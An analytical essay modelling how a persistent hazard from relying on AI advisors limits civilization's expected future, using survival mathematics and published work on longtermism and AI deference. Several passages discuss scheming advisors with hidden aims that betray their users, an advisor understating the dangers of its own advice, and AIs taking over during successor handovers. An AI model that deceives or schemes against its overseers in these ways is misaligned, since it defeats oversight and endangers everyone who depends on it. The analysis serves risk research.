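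His other reply works even if the hazard never falls. A civilization certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years could still create enormous value, perhaps by creating large numbers of happy digital minds. When a is 1%, civilization can expect at most 100 centuries, or 10,000 years, but each later century could be worth far more than the present one. If each were worth a million times as much, the 1.6v in the last row of the first table would become about 1.6 million v, although the advice hazard would still have removed 99% of what the action would otherwise be worth.

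*Extinction risk and longtermism* questions whether such a hazard recurs at all, arguing that some dangers get only one trial. Superintelligent AI may be impossible, or humanity may survive its arrival, and in either case the danger need not return every century. This objection applies to a flaw the advisor's designers built in at the start, which belongs in r anyway, but not to new versions of the advisor, new attempts at tampering or new decisions, each of which is another trial. The paper also concedes that some risk might persist after a successful transition, unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

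Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, put that question to the forum's readers. One of them, Leonard Dung, pointed to a paper by Christian Tarsney that calculates how high lasting risk can be before the longtermist case fails. As Thorstad describes the model, humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney asks whether a million dollars does more good by reducing extinction risk over that first millennium or by providing 10,000 years of healthy life today. Reducing extinction risk does more good if the later risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad then assumes that each new colony takes a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, and the threshold falls to about 0.145%. A constant advice hazard adds to this later risk. With b at 0.01%, an advice hazard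 of 0.1% keeps the total below both thresholds, while one of 1% keeps it below only the first.

In a podcast transcript quoted in Mathers's thread, Thorstad answers his critics by saying that they keep giving up zeros. Longtermists may start with an advantage of ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, and they respond to each objection by saying that they can lose a few. He doubts that their advantage would survive all the losses together. Counted this way, an advice hazard of 0.1% removes about one zero if every century has the same value, two if value grows linearly, and four if it grows with the cube of time. These losses hardly matter to someone who starts from Bentham's Bulldog's figure of 10⁵² future lives, but they do matter to someone who starts from 160v.

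Ord and Thorstad agree that reducing risk once is not enough, because later generations have to keep it low. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a one-in-ten risk and the target is one in a million per century, about a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Ord thought this part of the paper very good. He proposes a constitution for humanity that sets a finite budget of existential risk for the whole future and allows each generation a diminishing share. Any constant hazard, however small, would eventually exceed this budget.

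## How fast the hazard must fall for civilization to last

Civilization has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard falls fast enough. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the hazards of successive centuries, each below 1. The chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when these hazards have a finite sum.

The yearly hazards can have a large sum without making catastrophe certain. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) imagines someone who stores data on a hard drive and adds another drive every year, replacing any that fail. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of losing them all is 50% in the first year, 25% in the second and 12.5% in the third. Those hazards add up to 100% over time, yet the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever.

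### Proof of the finite-sum test

Suppose that the hazards add up to infinity. For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most e^(−h), because the curve e^(−h) never dips below the straight line that touches it at h = 0. Multiplying over n centuries gives

(1−h₁)(1−h₂)…(1−hₙ) ≤ e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

As n grows, the sum in the exponent grows without limit, so the right-hand side and the chance of survival both fall to zero.

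If the hazards add up to a finite number, then after some century the remaining hazards total less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one of those later centuries is at most that total, so a civilization that gets that far has a better than even chance of lasting forever. Its chance of getting that far is also above zero, because there are only finitely many earlier centuries and it has some chance of surviving each one. The overall chance of lasting forever is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero too.

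Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the same test in continuous time. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the area under the hazard curve, so this chance is above zero only if X is finite. When hazards are measured per century and are small, using their sum as X gives a good approximation.

A hazard can therefore fall towards zero and still make catastrophe certain. *Reflections on the extinction-explosion dichotomy* (2014) contrasts two ways the yearly probability of an accident might fall. If it falls by 1% of its current value each year, there is some chance that no accident ever happens. If it falls in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, an accident is certain to happen eventually. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, so is 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8, and each further block of terms, twice as long as the one before, adds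 more than another half.

### Exponential decline and power laws

The example curves that follow are invented, and nobody has fitted them to data. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% per century and halves at regular intervals:

- If it halves every century, the hazards add up to 2%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.
- If it halves every 10 centuries, they add up to about 15%, and the chance is 86%.
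- If it halves every 100 centuries, they add up to about 145%, and the chance is 23%.

An endless future with a steadily falling hazard carries the same total risk as some finite time at the starting hazard. Eubanks calls this finite time the "years at risk". When the hazard halves every 100 centuries, it is about 145 centuries. For any fairly slow decline, it is about 1.44 times the halving time, so a hazard that starts ten times lower but takes ten times as long to halve leaves nearly the same chance of surviving forever.

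Any hazard that declines exponentially to zero passes the test, but the chance of surviving forever can still be tiny. If the 1% hazard halved every 1,000 centuries, that chance would be about 1 in 1.9 million.

Under a *power law*, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t^α, where t is the number of the century. The total risk is bounded only if α is above 1 (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012, *Indefinite survival through backup copies*). With a hazard of 1% in the first century, the chance of surviving forever is about 98% when α is 2, 90% when α is 1.1 and 37% when α is 1.01. The chance is zero when α is 1.

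The hazard may also be the product of two factors that change at different rates. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/(1+t)², while advancing technology raises it in proportion to (1+t)^k. Survival is possible only if k is below 1. Similarly, if the chance of catastrophe per decision made on AI advice fell as 1/t², but the number of grave decisions per century grew in proportion to t, the hazard per century would fall only as 1/t, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

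The hazard must fall fast enough over calendar time, not just from one generation of advisors to the next. Suppose each generation halves the hazard per century but stays in use twice as long as the one before. If the first serves for one century at 1%, the second serves for two at 0.5% per century and the third for four at 0.25%. Each generation then adds 1% to the cumulative hazard, which grows without limit. A developer who compared only successive generations would still see exponential progress.

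### When survival is impossible but the expected duration is infinite

Take the hazard c/(k+t), where t is 0 in the first century, 1 in the second and so on. With c = 1 and k = 100, it starts at 1% and falls to 0.5% after 100 centuries. The chance of surviving n centuries is

99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × … = 99/(99+n)

because nearly everything cancels. Civilization has about a 50% chance of lasting 100 centuries, a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting a million. The chance of surviving forever is zero.

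The expected duration is nevertheless infinite. It equals the sum of the chances of surviving at least one century, at least two, at least three and so on. Those chances are 99/100, 99/101, 99/102 and so on, which is 99 times the sequence 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on, and that sequence has an infinite sum for the reason given above. Looking ten times further ahead adds roughly another 228 centuries to the expected duration.

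The two measures can disagree because they depend on different sums. Survival forever requires the hazards to have a finite sum, while a finite expected duration requires the *survival chances* to have a finite sum, which they don't if they fall to zero too slowly. For other values of c, the chance of surviving n centuries is roughly (k/(k+n))^c, so the expected duration is infinite when c is at most 1 and about k/(c−1) centuries when c is larger. If c is 2 and k is 200, for example, the hazard again starts at 1%, but the expected duration is only about 200 centuries. *The Economics of p(doom)* makes the same point in a footnote, using a survival chance that falls as 1/t.

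Civilization can have an infinite expected duration without any chance of surviving forever, but it cannot have a chance of surviving forever and a finite expected duration. If there is any such chance, each of infinitely many centuries adds at least that chance to the expected duration, making it infinite.

People would find it very hard to tell from experience which kind of curve civilization was on. The hazard 1/(100+t) and the hazard that halves every 100 centuries both start at 1% and reach 0.5% after 100 centuries. The chances of surviving those 100 centuries are also close, at 50% and 48%, but the chance of surviving forever is zero on the first curve and 23% on the second.

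### Floors and growth

The ceiling for a constant advice hazard also applies to one that varies but never falls below some level f per century. The chance of surviving forever is then zero, and the expected duration is below 1/f centuries.

If the hazard grows, the chance of survival falls much faster than the starting level suggests. With a hazard that starts at 0.01% per century and grows at a continuous rate of 1% per century, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 425 centuries, compared with about 6,930 centuries if the hazard stayed constant. By then, the growing hazard is still only 0.7% per century.

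*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) reports a similar effect. In its model, a civilization ends when one of many entities uses a civilization-ending technology. If a civilization has a 50% chance of surviving 600 years with a constant number of entities, that falls to about 190 years when the number grows by 1% a year. Both results follow from the formula ln(1 + gM)/g, which gives the median survival time when the hazard grows at rate g, where M is the median if the hazard stays at its initial level.

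Because of the logarithm, lowering the starting hazard adds relatively little to the median when the hazard grows. Cutting the starting hazard a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 0.0001%, multiplies the median by 100 if the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows at 1% per century, the same cut raises the median only from 425 centuries to about 884.

### Muñoz Morán's general model

All these curves fit into Muñoz Morán's general model, in which each period has its own risk and its own value, and the number of periods can be finite or infinite. For decaying risk, the model uses

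r(t) = r₀e^(−λt) + r_∞

where r₀ sets the starting level of the part that decays, λ is the speed of decay, and r_∞ is the level to which the risk eventually settles.

The report's proof that the expected value is finite uses the ratio test, which compares each term of a sum with the one before. Here the ratio is the growth factor of value from one period to the next, multiplied by the chance of surviving the later period. If the risk tends to a limit above zero, the chance of survival tends to a limit below 1. If value also stays constant, levels off or grows as a power of time, its growth factor tends to 1, so the whole ratio tends to a limit below 1 and the sum is finite.

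A footnote notes that the proof fails when the risk decays exponentially to zero, because the ratio then tends to 1 and the ratio test is inconclusive. But exponentially decaying risks have a finite sum, so civilization has some chance of surviving forever, and the expected value is infinite if each period is worth the same. For the hazard c/(k+t), the expected value is finite when c is above 1 if every century is worth the same, and when c is above 4 if value grows with the cube of time.

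Muñoz Morán also studies *persistence*, which is how long an action keeps the risk down. In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the risk is 0.2229% per year for the first century (about 20% in total) and 0.01% per year afterwards. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like the present one.

Cutting a risk is worth more the longer the cut lasts, but with diminishing returns. With exponentially decaying risk and constant value, cutting the risk by a ten-thousandth is worth 0.000105 years of the present world if the cut lasts one year, 0.005 if it lasts 50, 0.032 if it lasts 500 and 0.049 if it lasts 2,000. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions persist for more than 50 years. The report also warns that its figures for decaying risk can mislead, because they are approximations from only the first 100,000 years. If a risk decays to zero, the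 sum keeps growing without limit as more years are included.

A falling hazard strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% per century and halves every ten centuries, and an action cuts it by a tenth. A permanent cut raises the chance of surviving forever from 86.1% to 87.4%. A cut that lasts only the first ten centuries raises it to 86.7%, about half the gain.

### Infinite expected values

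If the expected value V_safe is infinite, the calculation is useless for comparing actions. An action that adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of reaching safety would have infinite value, and so would one that adds a millionth of a point.

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) notes that a declining hazard can give the future infinite expected value even when the future is certain to be finite. He compares this to the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. Anyone who traded something of infinite value for a ticket would therefore be certain to regret it.

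One remedy, the *overtaking criterion*, ranks options without giving them numerical values, so it does not measure how much better one is than another. One stream of value is better than another if, from some time onwards, its running total stays larger. A lower hazard this century, with nothing else changed, ranks higher because it raises the chance of reaching every later century.

Ord proposes measuring the difference with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include many sizes of infinity. An endless stream worth 1 per century has the value ω, and one worth 2 per century has the value 2ω. Under this method, a future with an 86% chance of lasting forever is worth about 0.86ω. The future with the hazard 1/(100+t) is worth only about 99 times the logarithm of ω, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. In both futures, cutting the first century's hazard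 from 1% to 0.9% raises the value by about 0.1%, so the comparison makes sense again.

Hyperreal values do not remove every difficulty. Ord acknowledges that his theory is *fanatical*, meaning that an arbitrarily small chance of an infinitely valuable outcome beats every finite one. He suspects the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand rather than in the values themselves. The expected duration is also very sensitive to the numerator c. With the hazard 1.1/(110+t), civilization can expect to last about 1,100 centuries. A permanent 10% cut lowers c to 0.99, and the expected duration becomes infinite. It seems unwise to let a decision depend on whether c is above or below 1, since no evidence could determine it so precisely.

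### Background risk still sets a ceiling

The finite-sum test applies to the total hazard, so reducing the advice hazard a to zero is not enough. With a constant background risk b, the total hazard never falls below b, and the expected duration stays below 1/b. Eubanks makes the same point about backup copies, which cannot save anything from a constant chance of universal destruction.

The table adds a background risk of 0.01% per century to several advice hazards that all start at 1%. The last column uses the running example, in which civilization faces two perilous centuries at 20% each before it relies on advice.

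| Advice hazard | Chance of surviving forever if b = 0 | Expected centuries if b = 0 | Expected centuries if b = 0.01% | Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if b = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 99 | 98 | 1.6v |
| 2/(200+t) | 0 | 198 | 184 | 3.0v |
| 1/(100+t) | 0 | infinite | 404 | 6.5v |
| Halves every 100 centuries | 23% | infinite | 2,400 | 39v |
| Halves every 10 centuries | 86% | infinite | 8,600 | 138v |
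| Halves every century | 98% | infinite | 9,800 | 157v |

A very small background risk b makes every infinite value in the table finite, but the resulting values differ widely. With the hazard 1/(100+t), the expected duration falls from infinity to about 400 centuries. If the hazard instead declines exponentially and quickly, the action recovers almost all of the 160v it is worth when there is no advice hazard. The expected duration could be infinite only if b also declined towards zero.

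### A finite universe

If the universe can support civilization for at most T centuries, its expected duration cannot exceed T, and it cannot survive forever whatever the hazard curve. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that such a limit could arise because matter may eventually become too unstable to store information, which would destroy every backup copy at once. It is then more useful to ask how much hazard accumulates before T.

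Suppose T is ten million centuries (a billion years) and b is zero. If the advice hazard starts at 1% and halves every ten centuries, civilization's expected duration is about 8.6 million centuries. If the hazard is 1/(100+t), the expected duration is only about 1,140 centuries, though it would be infinite in an endless universe. A constant hazard of 0.01% gives 10,000 centuries. The 1/(100+t) hazard would give a longer expected duration than that only if the universe lasted more than 10⁴⁵ centuries.

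For practical purposes, a finite limit removes most of the trouble with infinite values, but not all of it. Ord points out that the infinities return unless we are absolutely certain that the future is finite.

### Testing a proposed curve

A modeller can check any proposed hazard curve in five steps:

1. Write down the total hazard for each century, including b, in a single unit of time. The curve has to describe the hazard itself, and not an estimate that falls merely because people are learning about a constant hazard.
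2. Look for a floor. If the total never falls below some level f, the chance of surviving forever is zero and the expected duration is below 1/f, so go straight to step 4.
3. If the total falls towards zero, add up the hazards over blocks that double in length, such as centuries 100 to 199, 200 to 399 and 400 to 799. If each block's total is eventually smaller than the last by at least some fixed fraction, the curve passes. If the totals settle at a level above zero, it fails, and the expected duration is finite when that level is above about 0.69 and infinite when it is below. If they shrink ever more slowly, or settle almost exactly at 0.69, the blocks alone cannot decide the matter.
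4. Calculate the survival chance and expected duration for several finite horizons, since a curve can pass the test and still leave almost no chance of lasting a million years.
5. Change the shape of the curve's distant part, keep the early centuries nearly the same, and repeat the calculation. If the answer changes greatly, it depends on an assumption about the far future that early experience cannot check.

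If the advice hazard starts at 0.1% and halves every 100 centuries, and b is 0.01%, the expected duration is about 8,670 centuries. It must be below 10,000 centuries because the total hazard always stays above b. In the running example, the 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 139v, compared with 14.6v if the advice hazard stays at 0.1%. If the decline stops after the first 100 centuries and the advice hazard stays at 0.05%, the cut is worth about 26v.

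## Reasons to expect the hazard to fall toward zero

The value of reducing this century's risk depends heavily on whether the advice hazard keeps falling. Anyone who assumes that it will therefore needs a reason that holds for thousands of centuries.

Some people who study existential risk are confident that the hazard will fall toward zero. *Charting the precipice*, the Rethink Priorities report with the 18 premises, quotes a forecast that the rate of catastrophe quite likely "approaches zero within a few centuries" if civilization survives, partly because aligned AI would block misaligned AI and many other threats. The forecaster adds that, on a logarithmic scale, even a 50% chance of reaching such a state gives civilization almost the same life expectancy as certainty would. For example, if the safe state lasts ten million centuries, a 50% chance of reaching it adds five million centuries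 to life expectancy.

An argument that the hazard rate will fall toward zero must also establish how fast it will fall, because a rate can approach zero too slowly to give civilization any chance of lasting forever.

### Advisors that improve their successors

Good advisors might build better ones. Redwood Research, in its February 2026 essay on deferring to AIs, calls the condition for this the *Basin of Good Deference*. An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it builds are more so, and if neither it nor its successors take over or cause some other catastrophe along the way. The first advisor therefore only has to be good enough to start a process that corrects its shortcomings.

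The idea extends an older one about corrigibility. An AI that accepts correction would help people make it accept correction more reliably, so corrigibility would sustain itself. Redwood Research thinks deference also requires the AIs to avoid catastrophically bad choices and each generation to be wiser than the last, probably by more than ordinary work on capabilities would produce. People could fill some gaps at first, for instance by making the strategic decisions until they could trust a later AI with them, but human work would soon be too slow.

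The AIs would also have limited time, because they would have to deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects and bioweapons. Redwood Research uses the term *deference-goodness tax* for the ratio of the research effort needed to stay in the basin to the effort needed to advance capabilities. The tax might be negligible, or staying in the basin might take ten times as much effort as advancing capabilities. Redwood Research tentatively guesses that, after a good start, the AIs would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

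To turn this into a hazard curve, let q be the chance that a handover from one advisor to its successor ends in catastrophe. The finite-sum test then applies with handovers in place of centuries. If q starts at 1% and halves with each handover, the total risk over all handovers is about 2%. If q stays at 1%, 37% of histories survive 100 handovers and about 1 in 23,000 survive 1,000. The table shows cases between these two, also starting from 1%.

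| Each q as a share of the previous one | Sum of all the q's | Chance of surviving every handover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 99% | 100% | 37% |
| 100% | infinite | 0 |

A handover every two years means 50 in a century. If q stays at 1% per handover, the advice hazard is about 39% per century, and the 10% cut in this century's risk is worth less than 0.1v. If q instead halves at each handover, the hazard totals about 2%, nearly all of it within the first dozen years, and the cut is worth about 157v.

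The guess of over 90% isn't enough to determine which of these curves is right. A 90% chance of success fits a q that starts at 5% and halves with each handover, but it also fits ten handovers at a constant 1%, with 40 more to come before the century ends. The guess concerns the years of very rapid AI progress, so most of the 10% chance of failure should be counted in r, the risk of the perilous period, and the later hazard is still unknown.

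Whether q falls depends on whether advisors get better at aligning their successors faster than more capable successors get harder to align. If an advisor makes half as many mistakes at any given task, but the task is twice as hard, q stays the same. Redwood Research expects AIs smarter than top human experts to be harder to align. It also warns that people may find it hard to measure whether an AI is good enough, even where they know how to improve it. The AIs would have the same difficulty, so they might not know how much effort a handover needed.

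Outside pressure can also keep q from falling. Suppose another year's work would lower q from 1% to 0.5%, but the delay would expose civilization to a 2% risk from a rival project. A sensible advisor would hand over at once. Redwood Research accepts that the AIs may sometimes reduce overall risk by advancing capabilities beyond the level at which they can be confident of alignment. Advisors who had dealt with their rivals could take their time, which gives some reason to expect q to fall later.

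According to the essay, it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to enter and whether it exists at all. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like it exists and is more worried that it may be very hard to reach. Without a basin, people could still defer to AIs on other tasks, but not on making further deference go well. They would need a different end state, such as a pause of several decades while humans worked on alignment.

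The essay mostly sets aside scheming, which is its largest gap as a model of permanent dependence. An advisor with hidden aims would make its successors better at serving those aims, so the process that reduces misadvice does nothing about betrayal. If there is a 5% chance that the first advisor is a schemer and will eventually cause a catastrophe, civilization's chance of surviving the whole chain falls from 98% to 93%, however quickly q shrinks. That 5% belongs in r, but a new chance of scheming at every handover would be much worse, because q could never fall below it.

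### Preserving goals with error correction

Civilization could also stop the handovers by choosing an advisor and never replacing it. If each handover carries a 1% hazard, the chance of surviving twenty is 82%, and the risk from handovers ends if there are no more. But the last advisor would have to keep its aims for as long as people relied on it.

In *AGI and Lock-In*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss how an AI's goals could last. Unlike brains and institutions, computers can copy digital information exactly. If an AI kept its goals in one place, separate from everything it learned, its keepers could store many copies of them, compare the copies regularly and restore any that differed from the majority.

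Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption between one check and the next, independently of the others. The chance that most of the copies are corrupt is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five and 1 in 3 million with seven. Each further pair divides it by roughly 30. With 21 copies, it is about 3 in 10¹⁷, so a billion years of yearly checks would carry a total risk of about 3 in 100 million. This hazard doesn't have to fall at all, because people can choose a constant level too low to matter. (The calculation fails if one fault can reach every copy.)

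The keepers use the copies to preserve whatever was in the original, including any errors, which they restore if chance removes them. Suppose a flaw in the advisor's goals carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe per century. If people can still revise the goals, and have a 5% chance per century of finding and fixing the flaw, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about 9%. If they have locked the goals, the catastrophe is certain eventually, and there is an even chance of it within about 138 centuries.

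Revision can also spoil goals that were sound. Suppose the flaw is the same as before, the background risk is 0.01% per century, and revision has a 0.1% chance per century of introducing the flaw into a sound advisor. Locking the goals then gives civilization a longer expected future unless the original advisor is at least about 50% likely to be flawed. If that chance is only 0.01% per century, the break-even point falls to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for locking depends on how reliable revision is, as well as on confidence in the original.

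One compromise is to lock only the procedure people use to correct the advisor. Redwood Research imagines something similar, in which each generation of AIs passes on its willingness to accept correction and refines what that means in difficult cases. The procedure could also be flawed, but it might be easier for people to check than a complete set of goals.

An advisor can still fail even with a perfect copy of a sound goal. It may make an honest mistake about what the goal implies for a question nobody had thought of when the goal was written. If its goals are not separate from the rest of its thinking, they may also change as it learns. Its operators could store the whole system and periodically restore it, but they would lose whatever it had learned in between.

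According to Rethink Priorities, *AGI and Lock-In* predicts that a dominant aligned AI would withstand challenges from misaligned ones. Rethink Priorities calls such claims speculative and asks what freedoms people would have to give up for that protection. The prediction also depends on having the right AI in charge, since a flawed one would presumably be just as hard to dislodge.

### Running out of dangerous decisions

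The advice hazard also depends on how many grave decisions there are to advise on. According to the EA Forum entry on state and step risks, humans cause most existential risk, and human-made risks tend to be step risks. On this view, most of the danger comes from moving into new conditions. If civilization eventually reaches *technological maturity*, the point at which it has discovered practically every technology it can build, it will run out of new conditions to move into.

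The argument's strength is that it doesn't depend on how quickly civilization makes its dangerous decisions. If there are N in all, each with a chance p of catastrophe, the total hazard is Np whether they are spread over a thousand centuries or a million. In the example with 40 grave decisions per century, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, if the number per century halves every ten centuries, civilization faces about 600 decisions in total and has a 99.4% chance of surviving them all. If the number halves every 100 centuries, it faces about 5,800 and has a 94% chance.

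In one case of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's continuous model of transition risk, each doubling of the technology level carries the same risk of catastrophe, however quickly it happens. If that risk is 0.1% and technology stops after 100 doublings, civilization has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the doublings never stop, catastrophe is certain.

The argument depends on whether the number of dangerous technologies is finite, or whether the later ones are much safer. Rethink Priorities doubts that anyone can know this. Technological progress may have no limit, in which case new threats will always emerge, and even a finite list may include dangers nobody has thought of.

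The harder problem is that many grave decisions don't depend on new technology. A million years after the last weapon is invented, rival governments could still disagree about territory, and people would still have to decide who governs and how to change the constitution. If 10 of the 40 decisions recur every century, the advice hazard never falls below 0.01%. This limits the value of the cut in this century's risk to about 80v, even if the other 30 decisions disappear within a few centuries.

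Maturity would also leave the danger from existing technology at whatever level it had reached. If biology in its final state favoured attackers over defenders, it would do so permanently. Rethink Priorities notes that AI might then have to stop people from using biological weapons, and that the necessary surveillance might be politically impossible. But maturity would clearly help with the advice hazard by ending the chain of handovers, since the last advisor would have no better successor.

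### Buying more safety as society grows richer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that the hazard falls, but they start from nearly the opposite assumption, that technology keeps advancing forever. In their model, each advance makes the world more dangerous but also richer, and the extra wealth pays for safety.

In their main model, A is the technology level, which is also the most that society could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by banning risky kinds of production. The hazard rate is

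δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. A further number, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling consumption divides the value of one more unit by 2^γ.

The planner gives up consumption until the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the cost of the added risk. If C is consumption and v now stands for the value of civilization's whole future, this gives

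C^(1−γ) = βδv, so δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv)

The result depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so v levels off. C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking exponentially as people grow richer, and so does the hazard. Civilization has some chance of lasting forever.
- If γ is exactly 1, v grows steadily and the hazard falls only as 1/t. Catastrophe is certain.
- If γ is below 1, v grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a level above zero.

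In all three cases the planner can discount the future heavily, so this route to safety doesn't depend on people caring much about distant generations.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ at 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from macroeconomics, and with technology growing by 2% a year. They set today's hazard at 0.1% per year. In the simulation, the hazard rises for about 25 years and then falls, and civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. In the long run, the hazard falls by about 0.4% a year, or a third per century. If an advice hazard of 0.1% per century fell at that rate, it would add up to only 0.3% over all time, and the cut in this century's risk would be worth about 159.5v.

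That curve requires an enormous sacrifice of consumption. With the same settings, the fraction of potential output that people consume eventually shrinks by about 1.2% a year. After 400 years at that rate, they would consume less than 1% of what they could, although they would still be getting richer by about 0.8% a year.

Thorstad was objecting to an earlier version, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. Thorstad's complaint that consumption drove the risk no longer applies, because technology raises the hazard directly in the new version. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe the revised model withstands his criticism.

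Thorstad's doubt about whether money can always buy safety is harder to dismiss. He points out that more workers could stockpile food in case an asteroid hits, but they couldn't remove the danger with present technology. In the revised model, the doubt is about whether β is greater than α. If it is, a society can lower the hazard by freezing its consumption and putting every further gain into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it is, and accept that otherwise a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to nothing.

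The condition seems plausible for honest mistakes. A rich civilization could pay for more auditors, keep human experts in practice and have several advisors work on each question. It's much less clear that any amount of spending would expose a treacherous advisor far more capable than its auditors.

Thorstad also objects that the model assumes the best possible policy. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather leave the cost to others. Cognitive biases and short election cycles make matters worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result.

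Permanent dependence adds a difficulty, because the planner would probably rely on the advisor to learn how dangerous its advice was. If the advisor understated the danger tenfold and the planner believed it, society would spend too little on safety. A rough calculation using the formula and the simulation's settings puts the hazard at about 6.3 times what it should be, though it would still fall at the same rate. If the understatement instead doubled about every 140 years, the hazard would stop falling.

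The growth also has to continue. In the simulation's long run, the hazard falls only as the fifth root of the technology level, so reducing it tenfold takes a 100,000-fold advance in technology. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the exponent would have to be above 5 for civilization to have any chance of lasting forever. If a civilization's wealth grew with the volume of space it had settled, the exponent would be at most 3.

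This argument is hard to combine with the one from technological maturity, because the growth that pays for more safety would stop when invention stops. The hazard might be very low by then, but the model gives no reason to expect it to reach zero.

### The premises behind permanent safety

The 18 premises in *Charting the precipice* cover more than the later hazard. Six are about how high the risk is now, five are about AI's power to lower it, five are about the size and quality of the future, and two are about the moral theory used to value that future.

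The five premises about lowering the risk are that aligned AI can solve the other existential risks, that it also eliminates the risk from misaligned AI, that it stays aligned indefinitely, that no bad actor ever controls an AI that simply does what its controllers want, and that there are no unknown dangers. In this report's terms, the premises about lasting alignment and bad actors concern the advice hazard a, and the other three mainly concern the background risk b.

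Rethink Priorities gives reasons to doubt that AI could hold all these risks near zero. People may have to accept less capable AI in order to keep it aligned, which would leave it less able to deal with other risks. Nearly eliminating a risk could also take a far more advanced system than reducing it. AI might be able to predict a supervolcano or soften its effects without being able to prevent it, and wars between great powers may be even harder to prevent, especially if AI speeds up arms races. Because the whole case depends on so many uncertain premises, Rethink Priorities thinks it reasonable to assign it a low credence. Someone who relied on that case alone would have to be comfortable basing decisions on probabilities below 1%.

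That seems right for the case as stated, but the premises are stricter than a hazard model requires. An AI that "remains aligned indefinitely" never fails. A chain of handovers with a total failure chance of 2% still keeps 98% of the value, and even a constant advice hazard equal to b keeps half of it.

These five premises are probably strongly correlated. Rethink Priorities points out that an AI able to solve the other existential risks is more likely to be able to stop misaligned AI as well. If each premise has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 24% if they are independent and 75% if they are either all true or all false.

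## Reasons to expect a minimum level or a rise

There are five arguments against expecting the advice hazard to fall to zero. Advisors' aims may drift, new technology may raise unfamiliar questions, growing trust may raise the stakes, and people may slowly lose influence even if no advisor betrays them. Correlated failures also limit how much protection people can get by consulting several advisors, even though correlated premises strengthen the case for lasting safety. Some of these arguments support a minimum level or a rising hazard, but others support only a slower decline, which could still leave civilization some chance of lasting forever.

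### Faults that several advisors share

Suppose three advisors review every grave decision, each misses a dangerous plan 1% of the time, and a warning from any one of them stops the plan. If they fail independently, one in a million dangerous plans gets past all three. A fourth advisor would reduce that to one in a hundred million.

Engineers who design safety systems know that one cause, such as a software error or a faulty maintenance procedure, can disable all the backups at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, describe the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which is perhaps the most common way to allow for shared causes. It splits each component's failure rate λ into two parts:

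λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every component. If n advisors each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is then about

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The table uses p = 1%.

| Number of advisors | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
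| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.1000% |

With three advisors, the shared tenth of failures makes the rate at which all three fail together a thousand times higher than if they failed independently. Adding more advisors of the same kind barely lowers it. Requiring a majority instead of a single warning would not help, because the shared part is the same under any voting rule. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values between 0.5% and 10% for this shared fraction, β, depending on the component, though Rausand and Lundteigen say that its scores seem a bit arbitrary.

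Shared causes also weaken the protection gained by storing many copies of an advisor's goals. With 21 copies, each with a 1% chance of corruption between yearly checks, independent faults would almost never corrupt a majority. But if one corruption in a thousand reached every copy, the goals would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, or 0.1% per century.

These joint rates are minimums only if p stays fixed. If better training halved p and left β unchanged, the joint rate would also halve. The advice hazard would stop falling only if progress removed the advisors' individual faults but left the shared ones, in which case β would rise towards 100% as p fell.

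### Correlated errors in language models

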